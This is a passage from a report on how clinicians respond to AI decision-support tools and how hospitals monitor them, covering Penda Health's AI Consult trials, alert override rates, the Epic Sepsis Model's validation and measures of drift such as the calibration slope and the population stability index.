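A nurse in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, a study of a tool that predicts cancer patients' symptoms, wanted to know what had led to an alert and what the patient's trend had been beforehand. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. An emergency physician complained of "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs", and a nurse said trust would be higher if the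 tool showed who had entered the original information.

The table below rephrases these answers as questions a clinician might ask during an encounter. The last column shows whether a model card could answer each one.

| Question | Who raised it | Could a fixed card answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How old is each value behind this score? | Clinicians viewing early warning scores | No |
| Did the model use the latest entry, and who made it? | Clinicians viewing early warning scores; an Emory nurse | No |
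| Does the score reflect the treatment I just gave? | Clinicians viewing early warning scores | Partly: it can list treatments among the inputs, but not whether this dose reached the model |
| Is the score rising or falling? | Clinicians viewing early warning scores; an oncology nurse | No |
| What set off this alert? | An oncology nurse | No |
| Is my patient like the patients in the training data? | Dutch clinicians and AI experts | Partly: it can describe those patients, but the clinician has to make the comparison |
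| How uncertain is this prediction? | Dutch AI experts | No |
| What should I do about this result? | Dutch clinicians | Partly: general advice only |

Every question on the list starts from an output that someone is already looking at. The list doesn't include "is the tool running?", but this is weak evidence that clinicians don't need to know, because interviews built around a display are unlikely to prompt questions about an alert that never appeared.

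The Emory survey also shows that designers can learn little from a stated preference. All 57 respondents rated transparency as important or very important, but that is easy to say in a questionnaire, and they may have meant quite different things by transparency. When asked separately about six features of a rollout, they gave the highest average rating to not disrupting their workflow, and extra information on a screen can easily disrupt it. Only 22 respondents had used AI in clinical practice. Darla and colleagues could not calculate a response rate because they recruited partly through flyers and word of mouth.

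In the interviews, 7 of 11 participants preferred a mock alert with a full explanation and a link to the evidence over a brief one. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways at once. The patient was also hypothetical, and a clinician with 20 real patients might choose the brief version.

### What the answers imply for model cards

The Dutch interviews give some support for model cards. Participants asked for the training population, exclusion criteria and known limitations, which are the kind of information model cards contain and overlap with the source attributes that US certification is about to drop. But participants wanted a short summary inside the software with further detail on demand, and many clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about a model.

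The request for information about the training data is also related to runtime monitoring. The clinician with the N2 patient wanted to know how many N2 cases were in the training data to decide whether to believe one prediction. With a card, a busy clinician has to compare the patient with the training data. Software that already has the patient's stage could make that comparison and display a warning, much as COMPOSER labels some patients "indeterminate".

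Cards look more useful before a clinician starts to rely on a tool. In a qualitative study of decision support, Rahman (2026) concludes that explanations matter for initial trust and become less important as users gain experience. Many physicians also want a say in adopting AI tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, 55% of those who answered the question wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice and 30% wanted responsibility for it. Physicians in either role would have a reason to read a card before their employer bought the tool.

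### Whether clinicians can tell when a tool is wrong

Recent surveys have mostly covered clinicians' worries about AI rather than whether they would notice that a tool was wrong, out of date or switched off. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, came closest to addressing this when it asked 124 people whether, in the past year, they had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading. Of these, 31% had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

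The 35% figure suggests that many people in a position to know about errors cannot say whether any occurred. However, most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, and some may have been unsure because they do not use the tools themselves. ECRI published no response rate, and it released the figures while announcing an expansion of its own error reporting service.

Errors in a scribe's note are easier to spot than errors in a risk score. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 participating UK general practitioners who use AI scribes reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation. Complaints depend on both how common and how visible a tool's errors are, so the tool with the fewest complaints may not be the most accurate.

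Self-reports are also a poor guide to automation bias. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that flags bleeding in the skull. Four of them (6.2%) agreed that they looked less thoroughly at a scan after the AI had labelled it negative. That low figure may be accurate, but people cannot report an influence they are unaware of, and in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions greatly reduced the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists. More of the surveyed radiologists (30.8%) reported the opposite problem, saying that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions.

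The best-known UK figure on clinicians' concern about AI tools going out of date comes from a Royal College of Physicians (RCP) survey with a response rate of about 3%. RCP emailed 18,808 practising members and fellows in June 2025, and no question reported in its *Snapshot of UK physicians artificial intelligence in healthcare* received more than 582 answers. Of the 541 people who answered a question about their concerns, 48% (about 260) chose model drift. RCP describes drift as the algorithm changing over time, so some of them may have been thinking only of software updates. Concern about drift also doesn't show that clinicians can detect it, and 63% of those asked about their own use said they used AI in clinical practice rarely or never.

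In the same survey, 69% of 305 respondents said they used personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions. Hospitals do not control those accounts, so they have no straightforward way to log the answers or tell doctors when the model changes.

Clinicians can notice that a tool has been switched off only if they knew it was there. In the AMA survey, 9% of physicians were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered, down from 18% in 2024. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, commissioned the interviews with 17 doctors reported in *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*. Nearly all of them were using AI at the time. Some did not know whether the software they used counted as AI, but the doctors felt confident that they could manage its risks.

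### Whether they know how to report an error

For *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff in one Romanian network of hospitals, clinics and academic departments. Respondents rated their ability to explain, document and report an AI error, and their access to reporting channels and templates, from 1 to 5. The 27 nurses scored lowest, averaging 2.8 for ability and 2.6 for access. Legal and compliance staff scored highest, at 3.8 and 3.6, but they are much less likely to be present when a tool goes wrong.

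Of the 118 people who opened the questionnaire, 109 (92%) gave usable answers, though this is not the response rate among everyone invited. The 109 included managers and IT staff as well as clinicians. The 39.4% who had witnessed an AI error or near miss rated their access to reporting channels somewhat higher than the others did (3.2 against 2.8). People may learn how to report errors after seeing one, or those who already know how may be better at recognising them.

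Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they wanted to report errors as part of their normal work. They called a feedback function a "must-have", especially for recurring mistakes, such as a chest X-ray tool's misreading of nipple shadows. In the AMA survey, a designated feedback channel was also among physicians' top requirements for adopting AI.

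Experience so far suggests that many clinicians would not consistently use a button for reporting errors. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 of the 36 radiologists approached in the United States and Europe. Most of the AI projects they described were not yet fully live, and participants said it was hard to get users to record errors consistently because doing so added to their workload. This is the clearest case in these studies where what clinicians say they want may not match what they do, though a quicker button might make them more consistent.

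Formal reporting channels also have problems. Doctors surveyed for *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a Swiss study of electronic record systems in general, preferred to report incidents to colleagues and supervisors rather than to the IT department or through the official reporting system. In the UK, the health service news outlet HSJ (2026) found that the medical regulator's "yellow card" website for reporting faulty devices recognised only three of 23 registered suppliers of AI scribes. The regulator said people could have used a separate form, and it added the other 20 suppliers after HSJ asked about them.

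The Swiss study proposes a reporting button inside the record system that would automatically attach a screenshot and technical details. In a case like the missing lactate, the technical details matter more, because a screenshot of the nurse's screen at 14:00 would show a score of 38 and nothing visibly wrong.

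## How clinicians respond to AI output in working clinics

Some of the most detailed records of what clinicians do when a warning appears come from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Together the clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of their clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

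In January 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, a language model tool that looks for mistakes in the officers' own notes and decisions during the visit, unlike a sepsis score. Nobody checks its output before it appears. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and its first months in use, and shows how busy people respond to automated warnings, including warnings about missing data.

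### How AI Consult runs

An earlier version, launched in February 2024, ran only when the clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that officers used it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%) over eight months, with monthly use rising from 4% to 47%. Some officers saved it for complex cases and did not use it when a case looked familiar. Others complained about the network or about advice to prescribe drugs unavailable in Kenya. Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to click a button.

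The current version works as follows:

1. The officer finishes typing in one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another part of the record.
2. The software sends the model everything in the record of that visit so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers. It adds fixed instructions, which include summaries of clinical guidelines and examples of each type of result.
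3. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to view and acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer either leaves the entry alone or changes it, and a change starts a new check.

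Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, so officers could get one pop-up after another.

The green tick was also a late addition. Without it, officers waited in case a warning was still coming. A tick at least confirms that the check took place, which the missing alert in the sepsis example did not.

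Penda instructed the tool to give a red result when vital signs were missing, which is close to the warning about the lactate that the nurse never got. But when the tool also gave red results for missing details of the patient's history, there were so many alerts that Penda relaxed the threshold.

### What officers and managers could see

An officer saw results for the patient in the room, while Penda's clinical leaders could see the inputs, coloured outputs and final documentation for over 8,000 model calls a day. Reading a day's calls at 20 seconds each would take about 44 hours, so the leaders relied on a summary figure, the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the last result in any category was still red.

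Penda sent each officer the rate at which they left alerts unresolved, alongside their colleagues' rates. Many were surprised. Someone who deals with alerts one patient at a time may have little idea how often they leave them unresolved.

However, early in the rollout, Penda's managers had data on what AI Consult returned but not on what appeared on the screen, which was a serious gap. During this period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had returned several red results recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw these results, because the software was not yet recording acknowledgements and red alerts were not appearing reliably.

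### Errors and unresolved red results

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult. For the other half, it ran the tool silently, in "shadow mode", and logged its responses. The paper's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but its two groups, 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They used a five-point scale on which the lowest two scores meant a clinically meaningful error. The main analysis covers visits from 1 March, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

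The paper's text gives the relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which together allow the error rates to be estimated. For diagnosis, one fewer error in every 18.1 visits is a difference of 5.5 percentage points. Since that is a 16% reduction, the error rate must have been about 35% without the tool and about 29% with it.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
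|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

The absolute rates warrant some caution because two physicians rating the same visit had only fair agreement on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians also judged the notes, not the care itself, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded reviewers still make the difference between the groups hard to dismiss, but the study doesn't show how much patients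 benefited. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red result, even though only one group could see the alerts, so the alerts were apparently changing very little. Penda reviewed the red results, found them generally sound, and began coaching. Respected colleagues in each clinic demonstrated the tool, managers followed up with individual officers, and Penda publicly recognised those who used it well. The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

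Coaching probably explains only part of the fall, because Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable. Part of the fall also came before any warning appeared, as the share of visits that began with a red result dropped from 45% to 35% in the AI group. This suggests that officers had learned to avoid some common mistakes. But the officers who left the most red results unresolved got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had disengaged from the tool.

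A low left-in-red rate is also an imperfect target. An officer whose manager monitors the rate might clear a red result by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment. Some red results are wrong. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting everything.

The reviewing physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment result was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For treatment, the colours therefore separate riskier visits from safer ones. But in the reviewers' opinion, about a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error and about a third of those left in red did not, so a clinician would be wrong to treat the tick as proof that the plan is right. For tests, error rates were similar across the three colours (29%, 33% and 31%).

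### When the notes come after the decision

AI Consult can only check what someone has typed. Some officers were used to writing up the visit after seeing the patient, so a patient could have gone to collect medication before the officer entered the prescription and the check ran. Even a correct, clearly worded red result displayed within three seconds could then come too late to be of much use, because the officer would have to find the patient and reverse a decision they had already explained.

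Penda coached clinical officers to type during the visit and wait for the AI's result before taking the next step. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this was a major change for some of them. It may also be the hardest part of the project to repeat elsewhere, since a doctor in a crowded emergency department often has to treat first and document afterwards.

Alerts in hospitals can also come at bad times. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who receive, design or oversee pop-up alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinical lead described an alert that appears when a doctor is about to discharge a patient, about a critical result from five days earlier that nobody has acknowledged. The lead thought there were better times to show it, but other alerts already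 crowded those times.

### The later trial

A second randomised study began four days after the first ended and measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

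The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit or none. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, an ambitious target for a tool that gives advice.

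Many of the officers in the comparison group had probably used the earlier version of AI Consult in 2024, and some may have had the newer one a few weeks before. If clinicians form lasting habits from using the tool, as the fall in initial red results suggests, this earlier use would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. This response was high by the standards of hospital alerts, and the trial added no incentives for officers to follow the advice.

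However, the panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers ignored the advice altogether in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed it in part or in full. The most likely explanation is that partial changes often left out something the reviewers considered important. A record that counts any change as a response would not show such omissions.

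A warning can still matter a great deal to an individual patient. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's abnormal heart sound "on any other day" and credited AI Consult with helping her. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A single story can't show how often this happens, and one such case among thousands of visits would barely affect a trial's average.

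### Override rates and response times in hospitals

Most hospital alerts come from written rules, not AI models, but clinicians see both on the same screens and have to divide their attention between them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, from January to June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, cases where the user did not accept or acknowledge the alert. Users overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time.

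*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites earlier findings that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and warns that overriding can become a habit that causes clinicians to miss important alerts. An information systems specialist at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that an alert users accept 20% of the time is "a really good" one.

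Direct measurements of response time are hard to find. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a study of outpatients with sinusitis, clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge a pop-up about their prescription, and the middle half of responses took between 4 and 15 seconds. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% when the alert ran silently to 30% once it was visible. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the rise. But advice on supportive care, which the researchers tracked to check for general improvement, rose only from 66% to 71%.

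The sinusitis result suggests that clinicians who close an alert within a few seconds may still have read it, at least when the message is simple and the action is obvious.

### What checking costs

Suppose a clinician receives 60 alerts in a shift and spends 20 seconds checking each one, perhaps by looking up the time of the last laboratory sample. The checks take 20 minutes. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where 53,106 alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly 5 seconds each. At that speed, the 60 alerts would take 5 minutes. A hospital that expects clinicians to check every alert properly is therefore asking them to spend about four times as long on each one as those staff did.

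Sixty alerts at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, which is under 3% of a 12-hour shift. That total leaves out the time it takes to return to whatever each alert interrupted. The value of those minutes also depends on how often the alerts are right. If one in five is correct, as in the earlier testing of the San Diego sepsis threshold, the clinician spends 100 seconds for each correct warning. If only one in twenty is correct, the clinician spends 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes.

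The two Kenyan studies differ on whether AI Consult lengthens visits. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes for officers with the tool and 13.0 for those without it. An extra 3.4 minutes for each of 20 patients would add more than an hour to the day. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks, so officers may well have spent it dealing with the advice. In the later trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The officers may have become quicker with practice, or the two studies may have measured slightly different things.

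### Why a clinician does not respond

An override rate combines cases that need different remedies. For example, training will not help if the alert never appeared, nor will a more prominent alert if the clinician has good reason to disagree. The table lists five causes and how much one can learn about each from a record of clicks.

| Cause | Example | What the click record may show | What it leaves open |
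|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen | Penda's red alerts in the first weeks | No acknowledgement | Whether the alert appeared on the screen |
| Seen too late | An officer who enters a prescription after the patient has left for the pharmacy | The time of the alert | When the clinician made the decision |
| Judged wrong | An injection flagged red for a patient who cannot keep tablets down | A dismissal, sometimes with a reason | Whether that was the real reason, and whether the clinician was right |
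| No time | A Boston clinician entering orders for many patients in a hurry | A fast dismissal | Whether the clinician had read it |
| Someone else's job | A Mayo doctor asked to verify medications before the pharmacist has finished | The job role of the person who dismissed it | Whether a colleague later did the task |

An acknowledgement shows only that someone pressed a button. It is harder to establish whether the clinician agreed with the tool, or whether the tool influenced them, since they may have already intended to do what it suggested. Running the tool in shadow mode, where clinicians cannot see its alerts, helps to measure its influence. At Penda, the group without visible alerts showed how many red results officers would resolve in their ordinary work. A hospital's override rate normally lacks this baseline.

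In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) audited the earlier, click-to-ask version of AI Consult. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which an officer had asked for advice. The officer changed nothing in 62% of these visits, and in 362 visits the officer carried on with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. By the study's calculation, officers acted on 22% of the beneficial advice. The reviewers also found 115 harmful recommendations, of which 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes.

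Officers appear from those figures to have been more likely to follow the tool when it was wrong, but automation bias may not explain all of this pattern. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found many in which the model's output supported a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes, so the officer may simply have left a bad plan in place. The researchers also concede that they cannot know what a clinician was already thinking but had not written down.

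Ratings have a similar weakness. Obong'o and colleagues report that officers rated 31% of the earlier version's responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. Officers evidently liked a lot of advice that they did not use.

Both organisations had to talk to people to find the causes. Penda sat with officers in every clinic and found that the software was slow in practice. At Mayo, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic. Focus groups linked the rise to the end of universal masking for COVID-19. Al Wahsh and colleagues note that the executives' dashboards could not show why such a change happened.

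### Who is supposed to act

At Penda, the person who types the entry receives the warning and can usually fix the problem, but responsibility in a hospital is more divided. Mayo's most frequent pop-up, about unverified home medications, appeared 303,166 times in six months, and users overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share the work of checking those medications, and the alert appears if a doctor opens that part of the record before the pharmacist has finished. Outpatient clinicians accidentally trigger another common alert when they open the record of a patient in the emergency department. Neither alert's override rate is a good measure of clinicians' diligence.

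One of the Boston clinicians asked why doctors should get an alert about ordering antiseptic wipes when a nurse could do it. Part of the reason, according to people on the committees that approve alerts, is that some colleagues feared that without a pop-up someone would miss a step, a patient might be harmed and the accreditor might cite the hospital. An alert that nearly everyone dismisses can still be evidence that the hospital gave a warning. These interviews probably overrepresent people with strong views, because a mass email to about 444 clinicians produced only four volunteers and colleagues suggested the rest.

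When a nurse in San Diego answers the sepsis alert with "will notify MD immediately", the click does not record whether the doctor received the message or acted on it. A warning about a missing lactate value would be more useful to the nurse than to a doctor on another ward, who could easily dismiss it as one more pop-up.

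## What hospital monitoring detects in deployed tools, and how late

A clinician who sees a few dozen patients a week can't easily notice that a tool has become less accurate. Performance monitoring by a hospital team or the vendor is meant to detect such declines. The findings can lead a hospital to repair or withdraw the tool, which protects later patients, but the patients whose data revealed the problem have usually gone home by then.

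### How many hospitals monitor their tools

The best recent US figures come from a national survey reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models on local data after the models went live, and 58% had done so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they had done none.

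The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. Nearly one in five of these respondents didn't know whether anyone monitors these models, so a ward nurse is unlikely to know either. Monitoring was also less common in hospitals that probably have fewer specialists. The figure was 38% for independent hospitals and 62% for members of a larger group. These percentages appear to count only hospitals that monitor all or most of their models.

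The 79% probably overstates how many hospitals monitor their models regularly, because the question covered "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that checked a model once, a month after it went live, could give the same answer as one that checks it every week. About half of the hospitals (51%) responded. *AI Monitoring*, an account by health-system leaders whom the Institute for Healthcare Improvement brought together, reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that most lack the staff and money to monitor comprehensively.

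A hospital can also monitor the wrong metric. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would be readmitted. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), met the usual standard, but most of the patients the model flagged as high-risk did not return to hospital. The oversight committee found this only because it asked how often flags were correct, which is what a clinician seeing a flag would want to know.

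### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published an evaluation based on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A nurse who acted on a score in 2019 would not have had these results for about another two years.

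Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began (IHPI, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a university account of the study).

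The choice of definition can affect a model's measured performance more than a year of drift. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the model, the same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under one common in research and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that changed definitions between two annual reviews could therefore record a 0.09 fall in AUC even though the model had not changed.

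Later evaluations supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several Epic tools performed worse in outside studies than in the company's own figures. Across 22 studies of these tools, the average AUC for the sepsis model was 0.65, according to TechTarget.

The second version, which Epic released in 2022 and hospitals train on their own patients, is better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the first version ran silently. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis,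 compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. That cut-off was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

These figures leave out some of the fastest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at one site and 30% at another.

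As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original, by Epic's count. The count doesn't show how many of the organisations using the original had tuned it or still displayed its alerts.

Even a careful evaluation could miss the fault in the invented sepsis case. Wong and colleagues count a patient as detected if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the cut-off. The 71-year-old man's score crossed it at 16:00. If he met the definition of sepsis after that, he would count as detected, and missing the alert due at 14:00 would shorten the average warning time only slightly.

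### Label delay in four deployed tools

Kopanitsa followed four deployed tools for 18 to 24 months each, during which nobody changed their models, inputs or thresholds. The tools each produced between 68,000 and 1.24 million outputs. The table compares their performance in pre-deployment testing with their performance from the seventh month of use onwards.

| Tool | Outcome that shows whether it was right | Label delay | AUC, before and after | Calibration slope, before and after |
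|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration score on hospital wards | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 |
| Sepsis alert | Clinical diagnosis of sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic aid in outpatient clinics | Confirmed diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 |
| Risk score from CT or MR scans | Adverse outcome within 30 days | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 |

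The calibration slope shows whether a model's predictions are as spread out as the real risks. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. The deterioration score had a slope of 0.71, so if its predicted odds of a transfer were ten times as high for one patient as for another, the true odds would be only about five times as high.

Calibration generally worsened before ranking (AUC) did. In the sepsis alert's first six months, its AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, while its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86. A team tracking only the AUC would have seen almost no change. The exception was the imaging tool, whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 in the same period.

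Dutta and colleagues checked the Epic model every week for about six months and found no drift, which is compatible with Kopanitsa's results. They tracked the AUC and a related measure of precision, not calibration, and their study ended at about the point when the larger declines in AUC appeared in Kopanitsa's study. Kopanitsa's study covers only four anonymous tools in one organisation, so declines elsewhere may differ in size. It also excluded tools that staff had retrained or given new thresholds, which may have removed the best-maintained ones. *From Model Failure to System Harm* cites a similar case in a much larger system, a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose alerts became correct less often over time.

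A team also has to wait for enough cases, which can take longer than the label delay. Suppose a hospital sees five sepsis cases a week and its tool has been catching 80% of them. By a standard calculation, the team needs about 36 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Collecting them takes about seven weeks, and the last labels may take another two. During those nine weeks, the tool would miss about nine patients it would previously have caught.

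Some labels take even longer. Kopanitsa estimates that in screening for diabetic eye disease, specialists take days to weeks to grade the images, and referral results take months. Even an outcome that staff can record within hours may be an unreliable label. For example, if the intensive care unit is full, a patient who would otherwise have moved there may have to stay where they are, and the record then shows no transfer.

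The tool can also change the outcomes used as labels to evaluate it, which Kopanitsa calls label feedback. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never needs intensive care, the alert looks like a false alarm. A useful tool can therefore appear to get worse because staff act on its alerts.

### Signals available before the outcome

Hospital teams can watch several signals without knowing what happened to the patient. Kopanitsa measured most of these or listed them for other deployed tools.

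| Signal | When it is available | Why it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs missing | At each run of the model | A laboratory runs late, or a software update renames a field |
| Age of the data | At each run | A connection slows down, or nurses chart less often |
| Alert rate | Within hours or days | Patients are sicker, someone has moved the threshold, or an input is faulty |
| Distribution of scores | Within days, once there are enough scores | The same causes, including changes too small to affect alerts |
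| Time from alert to action | Minutes to hours after the alert | Staff are busy, or trust the tool less |

In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late data tended to increase before or alongside the loss of calibration. The sepsis alert's calibration was much more strongly associated with missing data than with patients' demographics (standardised coefficients of −0.38 and −0.04). The missing inputs were often recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, as in the invented case. How often staff acknowledged or overrode the alert had almost no association with its calibration (−0.06).

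This is reasonable evidence for tracking missing inputs on a dashboard, but it doesn't show that missing inputs caused the decline. Monthly data over two years give at most 24 points for each tool, and two quantities that both worsen over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis accounts for time, which helps, but a hospital would still want to check whether calibration recovers after it fixes the missing data.

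### The population stability index

To find out whether a tool's scores have shifted, a team can compare two periods using the population stability index. The team divides the scores into bins, such as high and low, and works out the share of patients in each bin during a reference period (*e*, for expected) and during the current period (*a*, for actual). The index is the sum, over all bins, of

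(*a* − *e*) · ln(*a*/*e*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A bin adds nothing if its share of patients is unchanged, and a positive amount if the share has gone up or down, so increases and decreases can't cancel each other out.

Suppose 10% of patients had high scores last spring and 20% have them now.

| Bin | *e* | *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
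| Low | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.118 | 0.012 |

The index is 0.069 + 0.012, or about 0.08. The hospital decides whether that is large enough to investigate. A team that set its limit at 0.10 would get no warning, even though the number of patients with high scores had doubled.

The result also depends on how the scores are divided into bins. Suppose the team had split the high scores into two bins that each held 5% of patients last spring, and the whole increase was in the upper bin, which now holds 15%. The same patients would then give an index of about 0.12, which is high enough to set off the warning.

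Small numbers of patients are another problem, because the formula doesn't include sample size. Against the same reference period, four high scores among 20 patients and 400 among 2,000 both give an index of 0.08. If the true share of high scores were still 10%, chance alone would produce four or more among 20 patients about 13% of the time, but would almost never produce 400 or more among 2,000.

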